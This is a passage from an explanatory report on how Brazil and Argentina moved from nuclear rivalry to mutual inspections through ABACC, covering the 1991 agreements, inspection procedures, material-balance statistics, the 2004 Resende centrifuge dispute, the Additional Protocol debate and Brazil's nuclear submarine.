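Brazil and Argentina also both resented the NPT and American limits on nuclear exports. Spektor argues that this resentment was stronger than any fear they had of each other, and that they treated cooperation as protection against outside pressure.

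### The 1982 war and the end of military rule

In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, which it calls the Malvinas. Brazil condemned the use of force but accepted Argentina's legal claim to the islands. It helped Argentina by representing its interests in London, giving its navy logistical support and making it harder for British warships to refuel on the Brazilian coast. Meanwhile, Brazilian intelligence concluded that it could not tell whether Argentina had the ability or the will to build a nuclear device.

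The Falklands War led military planners in Brazil and Argentina to think more about threats from outside the continent. The United States backed Britain, and a British nuclear-powered submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano*, causing nearly half of Argentina's deaths in the war. By 1984, Spektor reports, Argentine military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy in a regional war.

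Defeat in the Falklands War brought down Argentina's military government, though it could instead have pushed the country toward a bomb. Raúl Alfonsín became president in December 1983. He moved nuclear policy decisions from the National Atomic Energy Commission (CNEA) to the foreign ministry and wanted closer ties with Brazil to help repair Argentina's reputation and economy.

Brazil's transition was slower and left the armed forces stronger. Its congress chose a civilian president, Tancredo Neves, who died in April 1985 before taking office. His running mate, Sarney, became president instead, with close ties to the military and no popular mandate. The difference between him and Argentina's president explains much of what happened to Argentina's proposals for inspections.

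### Inspection plans that failed

| Date | Who proposed it | Who would inspect | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | West German negotiators | A South American agency, SUDATOM | Brazil was unconvinced |
| 1977 | US Congressman Paul Findley | Brazil and Argentina, in each other's plants | Brazil dismissed it, Argentina was interested |
| May 1985 | Alfonsín's government | Brazil and Argentina, independently of the IAEA | Brazil asked for more time |
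| November 1985 | Alfonsín's government | Brazil and Argentina, under "bilateral safeguards" | Brazil offered a working group instead |
| 1986 | Alfonsín's government | A regional agency, again called SUDATOM | The two governments put off a decision |

SUDATOM, a proposed regional nuclear inspectorate, began as a way to sell reactors. Other governments were alarmed that West Germany was negotiating with a country outside the NPT only weeks after India's nuclear explosion. Werner Ungerer, who led the West German delegation, suggested an inspectorate modeled on Euratom, which inspects civilian nuclear plants in the European Union. Local inspectors would cost less, and he hoped other regions would copy the idea and buy German technology.

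Brazil's reasons for turning down SUDATOM are not well documented. But the first two members would have been Brazil and Argentina, and Geisel was refusing any nuclear cooperation with Argentina until the dam dispute was over. Once Brazil accepted IAEA inspections of the German projects in 1976, West Germany no longer needed SUDATOM to make the sale acceptable.

Findley, a Republican from Illinois, had no commercial interest to promote. After visiting Brazil and Argentina in August 1977, he set out his plan in *Letter from US Congressman Paul Findley to Brazilian Vice-President* (1977). The two countries would renounce nuclear explosives and inspect each other's facilities, but they would not have to join the NPT, a demand that had repeatedly stalled American diplomacy.

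No government backed the plan. Brazil's vice-president noted after their meeting that Findley was speaking only for himself, according to a report published by the Wilson Center, an American research institute. Brazilian officials so treated the plan as a private citizen's idea, and the Carter administration dismissed it too. Argentina liked it better, partly because it might ease a dispute over safeguards with Canada, one of Argentina's main nuclear partners.

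Findley's idea had been rejected, but in January 1984 an American official told the Argentine embassy in Washington that the United States would welcome either mutual inspections or a joint renunciation of nuclear devices. The Wilson Center notes that these were Findley's two points. *American seeds of ABACC* (Patti and Mallea, 2018) identifies the same two ideas as the core of the inspection agency that Brazil and Argentina founded in 1991. It is still unclear how much Findley influenced the agency's founders.

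Brazil briefly took the lead in May 1984, when Roberto Abdenur, a diplomat on the foreign minister's staff, unofficially suggested that the two countries jointly renounce nuclear explosions. Argentina agreed, but Abdenur's ministry then found no support elsewhere in the Brazilian government and had to withdraw the proposal.

Alfonsín's offers of 1985 and 1986 met the same resistance. He wanted the two countries to show the world, without joining the NPT, that their programs were peaceful. The 1986 version would also have helped them drop their reservations to the Treaty of Tlatelolco. But Rubens Barbosa, a Brazilian ambassador, observed in 1985 that such a system would give Argentina's unsafeguarded program more legitimacy. Argentina had already announced that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil had not. Opening up then might have kept Brazil behind Argentina, and Sarney was too weak to make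 his armed forces accept it.

### Opening the plants, one visit at a time

The earliest visits were modest. In 1973 a Brazilian engineer, Julius Wilberg, toured Atucha I. In June 1974 the plant's director, Jorge Cosentino, welcomed a group from Brazil's war college. He explained how the reactor worked, told his visitors that its plutonium was under safeguards, and invited Brazilian technicians to learn whatever they liked there. He argued that the two countries could learn from each other because they had chosen different kinds of reactor, and that working together would answer foreign accusations that they wanted a bomb.

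Atucha I was a commercial plant that international inspectors already visited, so Cosentino had little to hide. The first step toward openness about secret plants came in 1983, when Argentina told Brazil about Pilcaniyeu in advance. The news would be public within days, but by sharing it early Argentina treated Brazil as a partner.

Alfonsín and Sarney first met in November 1985 at Foz do Iguaçu, on the border. Alfonsín offered on the spot to visit the Itaipu dam, which Argentina had opposed for more than a decade. Adolfo Saracho, who headed nuclear affairs at Argentina's foreign ministry, said the gesture meant the quarrel was over. The presidents signed a declaration that their nuclear programs were exclusively peaceful and set up the working group that Brazil had proposed in place of inspections.

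The working group did useful work. It brought scientists from the two nuclear commissions together with foreign ministry officials. It was supposed to meet every 120 days, alternating between the countries, and had met seven times by the end of 1988. In July 1986, three months after the Chernobyl disaster, the two governments agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents and to help in an emergency.

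The Cachimbo story broke the following month. In 2012, Saracho recalled that Argentina accepted the explanation about nuclear waste without asking for more because relations were so good. Ornstein remembered "some bewilderment" but no major concern. At a workshop in 1996, however, nobody challenged the view that the revelations had seriously worried officials and scientists on both sides. The 2012 witnesses may have played down their alarm in hindsight. Either way, Argentina chose not to make a public issue of it, and in December 1986 Brazil invited Argentine inspectors to a nuclear research institute in São Paulo.

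In July 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney to Pilcaniyeu. Two months later Brazil was ready to announce that it, too, could enrich uranium, and Sarney sent his adviser Rubens Ricupero to tell Alfonsín in person first. Ricupero later compared the effect to tying a game, after which both sides could agree to freeze the score. While Argentina was ahead, he said, it had been very hard to persuade reluctant members of Brazil's nuclear establishment to accept any limits.

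Alfonsín visited Iperó in April 1988, and the two presidents made the working group a permanent committee. Brazil then adopted a new constitution that restricted nuclear activity to peaceful purposes. In November, Sarney toured Ezeiza, Argentina's reprocessing plant near Buenos Aires.

Sarney could not have learned from his tour of Pilcaniyeu how much uranium the plant had enriched, or whether Argentina had another plant elsewhere. The visits mattered more for what the hosts gave up by allowing them. Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, advised Sarney against letting Alfonsín in because he expected demands for more openness to follow. Sarney let him in anyway, and the demands came as Nazareth had expected.

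### Scientists, presidents or the economy?

Sara Kutchesfahani, writing in Nuclear Engineering International in 2012, gives much of the credit to an "epistemic community", a network of experts whose shared knowledge and beliefs influence policy. In this account, Argentine and Brazilian specialists first united in the 1960s and 1970s in opposition to the international nonproliferation rules. The working group then gave them an official role and access to decision makers, and they designed the mutual inspection system that the presidents adopted. Sonia Fernández Moreno, an Argentine official at the inspection agency, similarly told Dunlap that trust began among engineers and then spread to political leaders.

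Some of the contacts were close. Carlos Castro Madero, who ran CNEA under the generals, knew his Brazilian counterpart well from years of meetings at the IAEA, and Ornstein thought this helped produce the 1980 agreement. But the experts could not bring about cooperation by themselves. Geisel received Cosentino's arguments in 1974 but put them aside until the dam dispute was over. Nazareth, one of Brazil's most senior nuclear officials, tried to prevent the visit to Iperó. Two presidents, rather than the experts, created the working group.

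The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, an introduction to the oral history, makes the clearest case for crediting the presidents. It describes Alfonsín and Sarney as facing three crises, over Itaipu, Pilcaniyeu and Cachimbo, and taking a "leap of faith" by trusting each other. But only Cachimbo came up while both were in office. Military governments settled the Itaipu dispute in 1979, and Argentina announced its enrichment success at Pilcaniyeu before either man was president.

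It is also unclear how close the two presidents were. Ricupero called their friendship sincere, while Mallea and Spektor write in the same volume that the two were not particularly friendly and had no common language, though a strong connection grew out of their meetings. Both men also had selfish reasons to cooperate. Each was trying to bring his armed forces under control, and opening a secret plant to a foreign president was a way to show that he was in charge of it. Still, the presidents had to overrule the officials who wanted to keep the plants closed, because no one else could.

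Two military governments signed the 1980 agreement, so democracy cannot explain how cooperation began. It does help explain why cooperation went further, because the military governments exchanged experts and uranium but kept their enrichment plants secret, and civilian governments later opened those plants.

Economic explanations fit the end of the period best. Finance ministries in both countries thought the nuclear programs cost too much and deterred foreign investors. Carlos Menem in Argentina and Collor in Brazil won elections in 1989 by promising to control inflation, and both wanted to open their economies. The presidential visits had taken place by then, but tight budgets had constrained the programs throughout the 1980s, which made limits on them easier to accept.

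Geisel's handwritten note is perhaps the best single piece of evidence that settling the river dispute mattered most. Scientists had given him good reasons to cooperate, and foreign pressure was growing, but he refused to do so while the dispute continued. After it was settled in 1979, the scientists, diplomats and presidents were all freer to act. If the dispute had continued through the 1980s, friendly engineers would probably have kept visiting Atucha while Pilcaniyeu and Iperó stayed closed.

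### Collor at Cachimbo

Collor took office in March 1990 as Brazil's first directly elected president since the dictatorship. Unlike Sarney, he had the authority to confront the armed forces over their nuclear work. He ended the secret program and gave up its test site, but kept the navy's submarine project, which he placed under civilian oversight and safeguards. Brazil therefore kept the ability to enrich uranium.

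In September 1990 President Fernando Collor flew to Serra do Cachimbo to close the shaft in front of the press. He threw in a spadeful of lime, which people once spread over corpses to hide the smell.

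## How the Brazilian-Argentine inspection agency works

Collor met Carlos Menem at Foz do Iguaçu two months after closing the shaft at Cachimbo. Their declaration of 28 November 1990 created the Common System of Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (SCCC), a shared set of rules for recording and checking all nuclear material in both countries. According to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International, the declaration also began reciprocal inspections and opened talks with the IAEA on a joint safeguards agreement.

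The experts who drafted the rules planned for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other country's plants. The presidents surprised them by asking for a new organization to do the inspections. *"A verification cotton" between crystals* draws on an interview in which Marco Marzo, a safeguards specialist who later became ABACC's secretary, explained why. He said that if one country's commission found an anomaly in the other's plants, it could lead to a conflict between the two governments.

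Suppose Argentine inspectors weighed the uranium at a Brazilian plant and found ten kilograms less than the plant's records showed. Under the original plan, an Argentine government agency would have been accusing a Brazilian one, perhaps because of a faulty scale. Instead, the inspectors report the gap to an agency that belongs to both countries, and its staff can ask for an explanation before any minister has to respond.

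The agency, ABACC, was also meant to act as a buffer between the two countries and the IAEA. Brazilian officials distrusted international institutions and worried about industrial espionage. Bernardino Campos, a former naval officer and safeguards expert, compared the agency to cotton placed between two crystals, which are hard but fragile. The governments did not want to go as far as Euratom, the European inspectorate, so they kept their national commissions and added ABACC alongside them.

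### What the 1991 agreements require

Menem and Collor's governments signed the agreement that created ABACC in Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991. Both congresses approved it, and it took effect on 12 December. Under the agreement, each country promises to use its nuclear material and plants only for peaceful purposes, and not to test, make, acquire, store or deploy nuclear weapons (United Nations, 1992).

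The Guadalajara Agreement also bans "peaceful" nuclear explosives, which both countries had long claimed the right to develop. The stated reason is that they are technically indistinguishable from weapons, and the ban lasts only as long as that remains true. Enrichment, reprocessing and nuclear propulsion for submarines stay legal, but each country must place all the nuclear material in all its nuclear activities under the SCCC, including material in plants it once kept secret.

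On 13 December, a day after ABACC came into existence, its first secretary, Jorge Coll, signed a second agreement in Vienna with the two governments and the IAEA. This Quadripartite Agreement took effect on 4 March 1994. It divides the work as follows, according to the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991).

| Party | Main obligations |
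|---|---|
| Argentina and Brazil | Accept safeguards on all nuclear material, describe their plants and admit inspectors |
| ABACC | Keep the accounts, inspect, and send its reports to the IAEA |
| IAEA | Make its own measurements and reach its own conclusions, but use ABACC's work, avoid duplicating it and protect industrial secrets |

On paper, either country could end the Quadripartite Agreement with the IAEA by leaving the two-country Guadalajara Agreement, which it can do by diplomatic note. This matters less than it did in 1991, because both countries have since joined the NPT, which requires IAEA safeguards. The IAEA (1999) confirmed in an exchange of letters that the Quadripartite Agreement satisfies that requirement, so a country that ended it would have to negotiate a replacement.

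Marzo recalled that IAEA inspectors at first doubted ABACC could carry out technical verification at all, and that it took three years to persuade them.

### Staff, money and inspections

ABACC is based in Rio de Janeiro. A commission of four people, two from each country, oversees it. Dunlap reports that in 2022 each country's pair consisted of one official from the foreign ministry and one from the national nuclear authority. A secretariat runs the agency day to day. One Argentine and one Brazilian lead the secretariat, alternating yearly as secretary, and each country supplies five more officials.

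ABACC borrows about 100 inspectors instead of keeping a permanent corps. Most have ordinary jobs in their own country's nuclear sector. The national commissions recommend them, and ABACC trains them. Each inspects plants in the other country and answers only to the secretariat during a mission.

Sonia Fernández Moreno, a senior ABACC official, told Dunlap that this gives the agency an advantage over the IAEA, whose inspectors may not know a particular technology in detail. An engineer who makes nuclear fuel is hard to fool about how a fuel plant works. That engineer could also bring home the other country's trade secrets, so the Guadalajara Agreement forbids inspectors to reveal what they learn, even after they leave ABACC.

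Marzo describes ABACC as independent of both governments. It is legally independent, but its inspectors return to national employers after each mission. Their findings are credible mainly because each team checks the other country and has little reason to overlook a problem there. These cross-checks would not help if the two governments cheated together. In the 1980s, some American and European observers feared that Brazil and Argentina might build a bomb jointly, and only an outside inspectorate could address that fear.

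Argentina and Brazil share ABACC's budget of about $5 million a year equally. This is too little for the agency to run its own laboratories, so it uses existing ones in both countries, and an Argentine laboratory may analyze a Brazilian sample. The IAEA's regular safeguards budget is much larger, at around €150 million according to Marzo (2025) in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*. In 2023 the IAEA had about 300 inspectors, who spent more than 14,000 days in the field.

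In 2020 ABACC carried out 114 inspections at 77 sites, 51 in Argentina and 26 in Brazil, using 889 inspector-days. Its staff made another 70 visits to check the design of plants. According to ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries*, the agency completed its full plan that year despite the pandemic. The number of inspections has been fairly steady. The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists between 99 and 123 a year from 2010 to 2014.

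By April 2025 ABACC had carried out more than 3,500 inspections, including more than 350 unannounced ones. Marzo estimates that three or four ABACC inspectors are in the field on an average day.

### One inspection from start to finish

At a Brazilian plant that makes reactor fuel from uranium enriched to 4 percent, for example, the process begins before any uranium arrives. The government submits a description of the plant through ABACC, covering its purpose, capacity and layout, how material will move through it, and how the operator will measure that material.

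ABACC and the IAEA each study this design information. They divide the plant into material balance areas, which are zones where inspectors can determine how much nuclear material enters, leaves and remains. They also choose the points for key measurements. Inspectors then visit to check that the building matches the description.

A government can protect secrets at this stage by asking for a separate balance area around a sensitive step, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out. It can also insist that IAEA staff read the most sensitive drawings on its own premises or ABACC's, without taking copies away. A later dispute over Brazil's centrifuges concerned how much inspectors should be able to see.

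Once the plant is running, the operator records the weight, composition and movement of every batch and keeps the records for at least five years. The national authorities send ABACC three kinds of report:

- **Inventory change reports** list what came in and went out, usually each month.
- **Physical inventory listings** show every batch that the operator found during a stocktaking, usually once a year.
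- **Material balance reports** compare the stocktaking with the books.

ABACC combines these reports into central accounts and passes the reports on to the IAEA. The IAEA should receive notice of a change in the plant's stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened.

IAEA inspectors normally give a week's notice of a routine visit to a plant like this one. For plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, they need to give only 24 hours. They can also make some routine inspections without notice, which makes it harder for an operator to hide missing material by borrowing replacements from elsewhere. ABACC conducts most of its inspections jointly with the IAEA.

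The inspectors first check the plant's own records against the reports. Since 2004 the two agencies have used an auditing system that ABACC developed. The inspectors then count the containers, compare their identification numbers with the list, and weigh some of them. They also measure the uranium's radiation from outside the containers, which can show roughly how enriched the uranium is.

For greater precision, inspectors take small samples to a laboratory. ABACC and IAEA inspectors collect their samples together, from the same randomly chosen items. They are not allowed to operate the plant's machinery, so they ask its staff to move a container or draw off the material.

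Uranium at enrichment plants is awkward to sample because it is in a corrosive gas, uranium hexafluoride. ABACC developed the ABACC-Cristallini method, which is quicker and less intrusive, and began using it in 2024.

Inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it, so inspectors who have already measured the contents can often check the seal instead of measuring again. Cameras record movements at places such as the ponds that hold used reactor fuel. In 2019 ABACC reported that it had equipment in place at two power reactors, Atucha II in Argentina and Angra 2 in Brazil, to check the surveillance systems remotely.

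After the visit the inspectors return to Rio and write a report. The secretariat evaluates it and tells the national authority the result. The IAEA also receives ABACC's inspection reports but must reach its own conclusion. For each material balance area, the IAEA states how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is.

Marzo thinks this arrangement wastes effort. About 37 percent of the IAEA's safeguards spending is on states that Euratom or ABACC also inspects, and he complains that the IAEA has never seriously considered how to use their findings in its own evaluations. As ABACC's former secretary, he is not neutral. The IAEA could probably cut some duplication, but if it relied mainly on ABACC, other governments would lose the opinion of inspectors who work for neither country.

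### Does the material balance?

The yearly stocktaking allows the inspectors to test whether any declared material has gone missing. They subtract what they find from what the books say should be there:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose the fuel plant starts the year with 10,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 40,000 and ships 38,000. The books then show 12,000 kilograms. If the stocktaking finds 11,988, 12 kilograms are unaccounted for.

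As in South Africa, inspectors have to judge the gap against the measurement errors. If these are independent of each other, inspectors combine them by squaring each one, adding the squares and taking the square root. Suppose the standard error is 6 kilograms for each of the two stocks, and 12 kilograms each for the year's receipts and shipments:

*combined error = √(6² + 12² + 12² + 6²) = √360 ≈ 19 kilograms*

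Twice this error is about 38 kilograms, so a gap of 12 kilograms is unremarkable. It could easily come from the scales alone.

That doesn't prove nobody took anything. Even a loss of 38 kilograms would trigger an alarm only about half the time, because random error is as likely to make the loss look smaller as larger. A loss would have to be about 69 kilograms to have a 95 percent chance of triggering an alarm.

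The errors may not be independent either. A badly calibrated scale errs in the same direction every time, so averaging a year of measurements does not remove the error. Operators therefore have to record how they calibrated their instruments and estimate both random and systematic errors.

Inspectors also need to know how much material would matter. The IAEA calls this a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The Quadripartite Agreement leaves the figures to the IAEA, which uses these:

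| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kilograms |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kilograms of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kilograms of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |

These are planning figures. The amount in a real bomb depends on its design, and South Africa's simple bombs needed far more. The figure for low-enriched uranium is higher because a state would have to enrich the material further before it could make a weapon.

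At 4 percent enrichment, 1,875 kilograms of uranium contain 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The balance at the imaginary fuel plant would almost certainly reveal a loss that large in a single year, unlike the balance at South Africa's pilot enrichment plant. Large plants are harder to check than small ones because the errors tend to grow with the amount of material a plant handles, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same.

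The rules on how often the IAEA may visit also focus on bomb material. The IAEA measures stocks in "effective kilograms", which for enriched uranium means the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. About 3,100 kilograms of 4 percent uranium and about 6 kilograms of 90 percent uranium both come to 5 effective kilograms. A plant with no more than that gets at most one routine IAEA inspection a year. The limit for the imaginary fuel plant would be about 124 inspector-days, though under the agreement the IAEA should use as few as it needs.

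### How many items to check

A balance is only as good as the closing stock, and inspectors rarely have time to measure every container. They check a random selection instead. If a store holds N items, of which d are false, and the inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one false item is:

*chance of detection = 1 − C(N−d, n) / C(N, n)*

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N, and C(N−d, n) is the number of those selections that contain no false items. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the inspectors miss the fraud.

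Suppose the fuel plant stores 100 containers, each with 15 kilograms of uranium-235. To divert one significant quantity of 75 kilograms, the operator would have to empty five of them and fill them with something else. The inspectors choose 45 containers at random. They will miss the fraud only if all five false containers are among the 55 they leave alone:

*55/100 × 54/99 × 53/98 × 52/97 × 51/96 ≈ 0.046*

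The chance of detection is therefore about 95 percent. The table shows how it changes with the number of false items and the size of the store.

| Items in store | False items | Items checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 42% |
| 100 | 5 | 45 | 95% |
| 100 | 1 | 45 | 45% |
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 57 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 450 | 95% |

Inspectors need to check only a small share of a large store if a cheat would have to falsify many items. When 5 percent of the items are false, 57 checks are enough for a store of 1,000, compared with 45 for a store of 100. But if one item holds enough material for a bomb, a cheat needs to falsify only that one. Inspectors then have to check nearly all the items, because their chance of finding a single false item equals the share they check.

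The formula assumes that checking a false item always exposes it. An operator could make detection harder by taking a little from many containers. If the operator removed one kilogram of uranium-235 from each of 75 containers, none would be empty, and a quick reading might not reveal the shortage. But three-quarters of the containers would then be false, so three accurate measurements would have an almost 99 percent chance of including at least one of them.

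Inspectors therefore combine many quick checks with a few precise ones. In 2020, for example, ABACC carried out 177 weighings and 650 measurements with instruments that leave the material intact, but took only 34 samples for laboratory analysis.

Random selection also has to be unpredictable. If the operator knew which 45 containers the inspectors would choose, the chance of detection would fall to zero. The operator must also commit to a list of the store's contents before the inspectors choose.

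### When the figures do not match

Most discrepancies probably have ordinary explanations. A clerk may have copied a number wrongly, or some uranium may be stuck in a pipe. The supplier's scale and the plant's scale may also give different weights for the same shipment, a difference the accounts record on a separate line. Suppose the fuel plant's next balance shows 90 kilograms missing, nearly five times the standard error. That is only about a twentieth of a significant quantity, but it is too much to attribute to chance, so inspectors would check the records, test the instruments and measure again.

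If the gap remains, the secretariat must immediately tell ABACC's commission, as the Guadalajara Agreement requires for any discrepancy in either country's records. The commission informs the government concerned, which must correct the problem. Both countries have members on the commission, so neither can use the agency to hide a discrepancy from the other. If a government breaks its commitments, the commission reports this to both governments.

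Under the second procedure, ABACC has to send the IAEA a special report without delay if the loss may exceed an agreed limit, or if a seal or barrier has unexpectedly changed so that someone could have removed material. The IAEA can ask for more explanation and carry out a special inspection. It needs the agreement of ABACC and the government to inspect places outside its normal access. If they refuse, the matter can go to the IAEA's Board of Governors or to five arbitrators.

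Arbitration could take a long time, which would help a government with something to hide. The Centre for International Law text therefore lets the board demand urgent action before a dispute is settled. If the board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion, it may report the case, and nobody can take that finding to arbitration. NTI notes that non-compliance would be referred to the UN Security Council.

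ABACC cannot punish anyone. Neither country has a majority on its commission, and the two governments have to settle disagreements about the Guadalajara Agreement between themselves. After a serious breach, the injured country may suspend or end the agreement, provided it notifies the UN and the Organization of American States. This remedy is odd, because the injured country would give up its right to inspect just when it had most reason to use it. The greater deterrent to cheating is that the agreement would no longer bar the injured country from building a bomb, though the NPT and the Treaty of Tlatelolco still would.

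## Disputes over secrecy and the limits of the two-country model

The best-known dispute over inspections in either country was about hidden equipment, not missing uranium. In early 2004, IAEA inspectors visited a new enrichment plant at Resende, about 100 kilometers from Rio de Janeiro, and found that Brazil had covered up some of the equipment. Officials admitted this but argued that Brazil did not have to disclose every detail of its process, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*.

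Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* gives the fullest account of the quarrel. In 2000 Brazil's state fuel company signed a contract to equip Resende with navy-designed centrifuges. They used two magnetic bearings instead of one, which Brazil regarded as a valuable commercial secret. The IAEA wanted to see the whole hall where the machines stood. Brazil wanted to keep the sensitive parts covered, reportedly because it feared that two hours would be too little time to cover them before a visit.

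The NPT gave Brazil some support, since it requires safeguards to avoid "hampering the economic and technological development of the parties", as NTI's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions* points out. But the dispute came just after A. Q. Khan had admitted supplying enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The United States pressed Brazil for full access because it worried that Iran would follow Brazil's example, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*.

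### What the inspectors could see

Brazil eased its limits on access in stages. The news agency ANBA reported that the government said only the centrifuges had been closed off from the start, but the Arms Control Association describes much tighter limits in April.

| Visit in 2004 | What inspectors could see or check |
|---|---|
| February and March | Everything except the centrifuges, according to Brazil |
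| April | The area around the plant, and uranium arriving and leaving |
| 19 October | The centrifuges' pipes and valves, but no parts behind the panels |
| 16–18 November | The plant's design, and Brazil's plans for starting it up |

The two sides reached a deal in late November. Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first four cascades (groups of linked centrifuges), but it had to redesign the casings of later machines. The IAEA would add seals and surveillance at the points where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said this would allow "credible inspections" while protecting Brazil's commercial secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

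Inspectors can check an enrichment plant without knowing how its machines work. Suppose a plant takes in 10,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains 70 kilograms of uranium-235. If the plant enriches uranium to 4 percent and leaves 0.3 percent in the waste, it should produce about 1,080 kilograms of enriched uranium and 8,920 kilograms of depleted uranium:

*70 kg in = 43 kg in the product + 27 kg in the waste*

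If the operators secretly removed highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the right side would come to only 45. This sum does not depend on the design of the bearings.

The operators could evade this check by feeding in a little over six tonnes of undeclared natural uranium through a hidden pipe to make the same 25 kilograms, then removing the waste in secret. The declared figures would still balance. Pipes and valves show where gas can enter or leave and how the machines connect, so they were more useful to the inspectors than the bearings. By October Brazil had let inspectors see the pipes and valves.

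IAEA officials were reportedly confident that the plan was adequate. Some outside experts doubted that safeguards at any centrifuge plant could rule out undeclared production, and some estimated that Resende could make enough material for six bombs a year. Brazil vigorously denied this.

The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argues that Brazil more likely used the panels to hide where its design came from than to protect a commercial secret. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German centrifuge firm whom Germany wanted to prosecute for selling blueprints to Iraq, and there was evidence that he had helped Brazil too. Brazil's science minister said the technology was "100 percent Brazilian", which is hard to believe because the armed forces had bought centrifuge parts and blueprints in Europe. Brazil also reportedly had no plans to export the product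 before 2015, which weakens the commercial explanation.

Even if the Wisconsin Project is right, the inspectors did not need to know who designed the centrifuges to tell whether uranium was missing. But a government can use the same panel to protect a trade secret or to hide an illegal purchase or an extra pipe, and inspectors cannot easily tell which it is doing.

### Why neither country signed the Additional Protocol

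Ordinary safeguards are worst at finding hidden uranium. The IAEA offers the Additional Protocol so that it can conclude that a state has no undeclared material or activities, according to ABACC's *Impact of the application of integrated safeguards in the pressurized water reactors* (2026). Without the protocol, the IAEA does not apply safeguards to a new enrichment plant until uranium goes in.

Brazil considered signing a protocol, and its government was vetting the text carefully, according to Roberto Abdenur, whose disclosure is reported in the Arms Control Association's *Brazil May Permit Broader Inspections*. Abdenur had suggested a joint renunciation of nuclear explosions in 1984 and was ambassador to Washington by 2004. Another Brazilian diplomat said that an open democracy with a good record did not need a protocol. Squassoni and Fite add that Brazil had joined the NPT on the assumption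 that it would not have to accept further safeguards.

American policy toward India made it harder to persuade Brazil to accept more safeguards. From 2005 the United States worked to open nuclear trade with India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. Kassenova notes that India's own protocol gives the IAEA no authority to look for undeclared activities. Brazil, which had joined the treaty and put all its nuclear material under safeguards, could reasonably ask why it should accept more.

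Costa, in a University of Brasília dissertation, finds that in the 2000s Brazil wanted technological autonomy and international status, while Argentina wanted foreign markets. An exporter gains more from reassuring its customers, and advisers to President Mauricio Macri, who took office in 2015, favored signing the protocol. A group of Argentine academics and security specialists replied in 2016 that signing without Brazil would end the system the two countries had built. That overstates the legal effect, because a protocol supplements a safeguards agreement and does not replace it. The political risk was more realistic, since Brazil would be alone in refusing if Argentina signed.

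The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, faced this refusal in 2011. It wanted members to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to countries with an Additional Protocol. Brazil and Argentina, both members, insisted that the group recognize ABACC, so the final text also accepts countries that apply suitable IAEA safeguards through a regional system.

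The two sides read the compromise differently. Brazil's foreign ministry called ABACC's safeguards "an alternative criterion to the Additional Protocol". But the text accepts regional arrangements "pending" a protocol, which several specialists took to mean that both countries should eventually sign one. The group's chairman, Piet de Klerk, said the protocol was the norm. The wording let everyone agree in 2011 but set no deadline.

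Brazil has not changed its position since. Its delegation told the NPT review conference on 5 May 2026 that Additional Protocols were voluntary and that nobody could make them a condition for using rights under the treaty.

Argentina's position is less settled. Its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, signed in October 1997, expires in 2027. In March, the Argentine Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement following the 19th Meeting of the U.S.-Argentina Joint Standing Committee* (2026) committed both governments to finishing a replacement quickly. It praised IAEA safeguards but did not mention the protocol. NoticiasNet's *El Gobierno busca renovar su acuerdo nuclear con Estados Unidos* (2026) reported that the technical details were complete by August and that Argentina hoped to sign before the end of the year.

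Argentina wants nuclear business with the United States as well as a new legal text. Later that month its secretary for nuclear affairs, Federico Ramos Napoli, offered fuel services, components and engineering to the American nuclear industry in Washington, according to iProfesional's *Argentina y Estados Unidos mantuvieron reuniones para una cooperación nuclear* (2026). U-238's *Argentina y Estados Unidos buscan acercar posiciones para desarrollar juntos el negocio* (2026) reported in early November that he met American officials again in South Korea to discuss a new research reactor, uranium mining and small power reactors. Argentina's nuclear cooperation with Russia has stopped, according to IntelliNews' *Russia-Argentina nuclear cooperation grinds to halt as Milei pivots to US* (2026).

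The United States therefore has more influence over Argentine nuclear policy than it has had for years. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks states' positions on disarmament, urges Argentina to conclude a protocol. Kassenova thought in 2016 that Argentina would rather decide jointly with Brazil but might go first. Argentina going first now looks more likely.

### The submarine that will take its fuel out of reach

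Brazil's navy began enriching uranium because it wanted nuclear-powered submarines. The first, the *Álvaro Alberto*, is now due in 2038, 13 years late, and the navy says it needs another $194 million a year, as Petrov (2026) reports in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*.

Safeguards depend on inspectors being able to return and count the nuclear material. Nuclear submarines can stay at sea, out of inspectors' reach, far longer than other submarines. No NPT member except the five recognized nuclear powers has ever had one, according to WorldECR (2022), a journal on export controls. A navy also has good reasons to hide its reactor's design and the submarine's movements from a foreign inspector.

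Brazil says its submarine will carry only conventional weapons and use low-enriched uranium, which is enriched to less than 20 percent. This is safer than the weapons-grade fuel some navies use, but as with ordinary reactor fuel, most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade is already done. A state with its own enrichment plant could do the rest quickly if it diverted the fuel.

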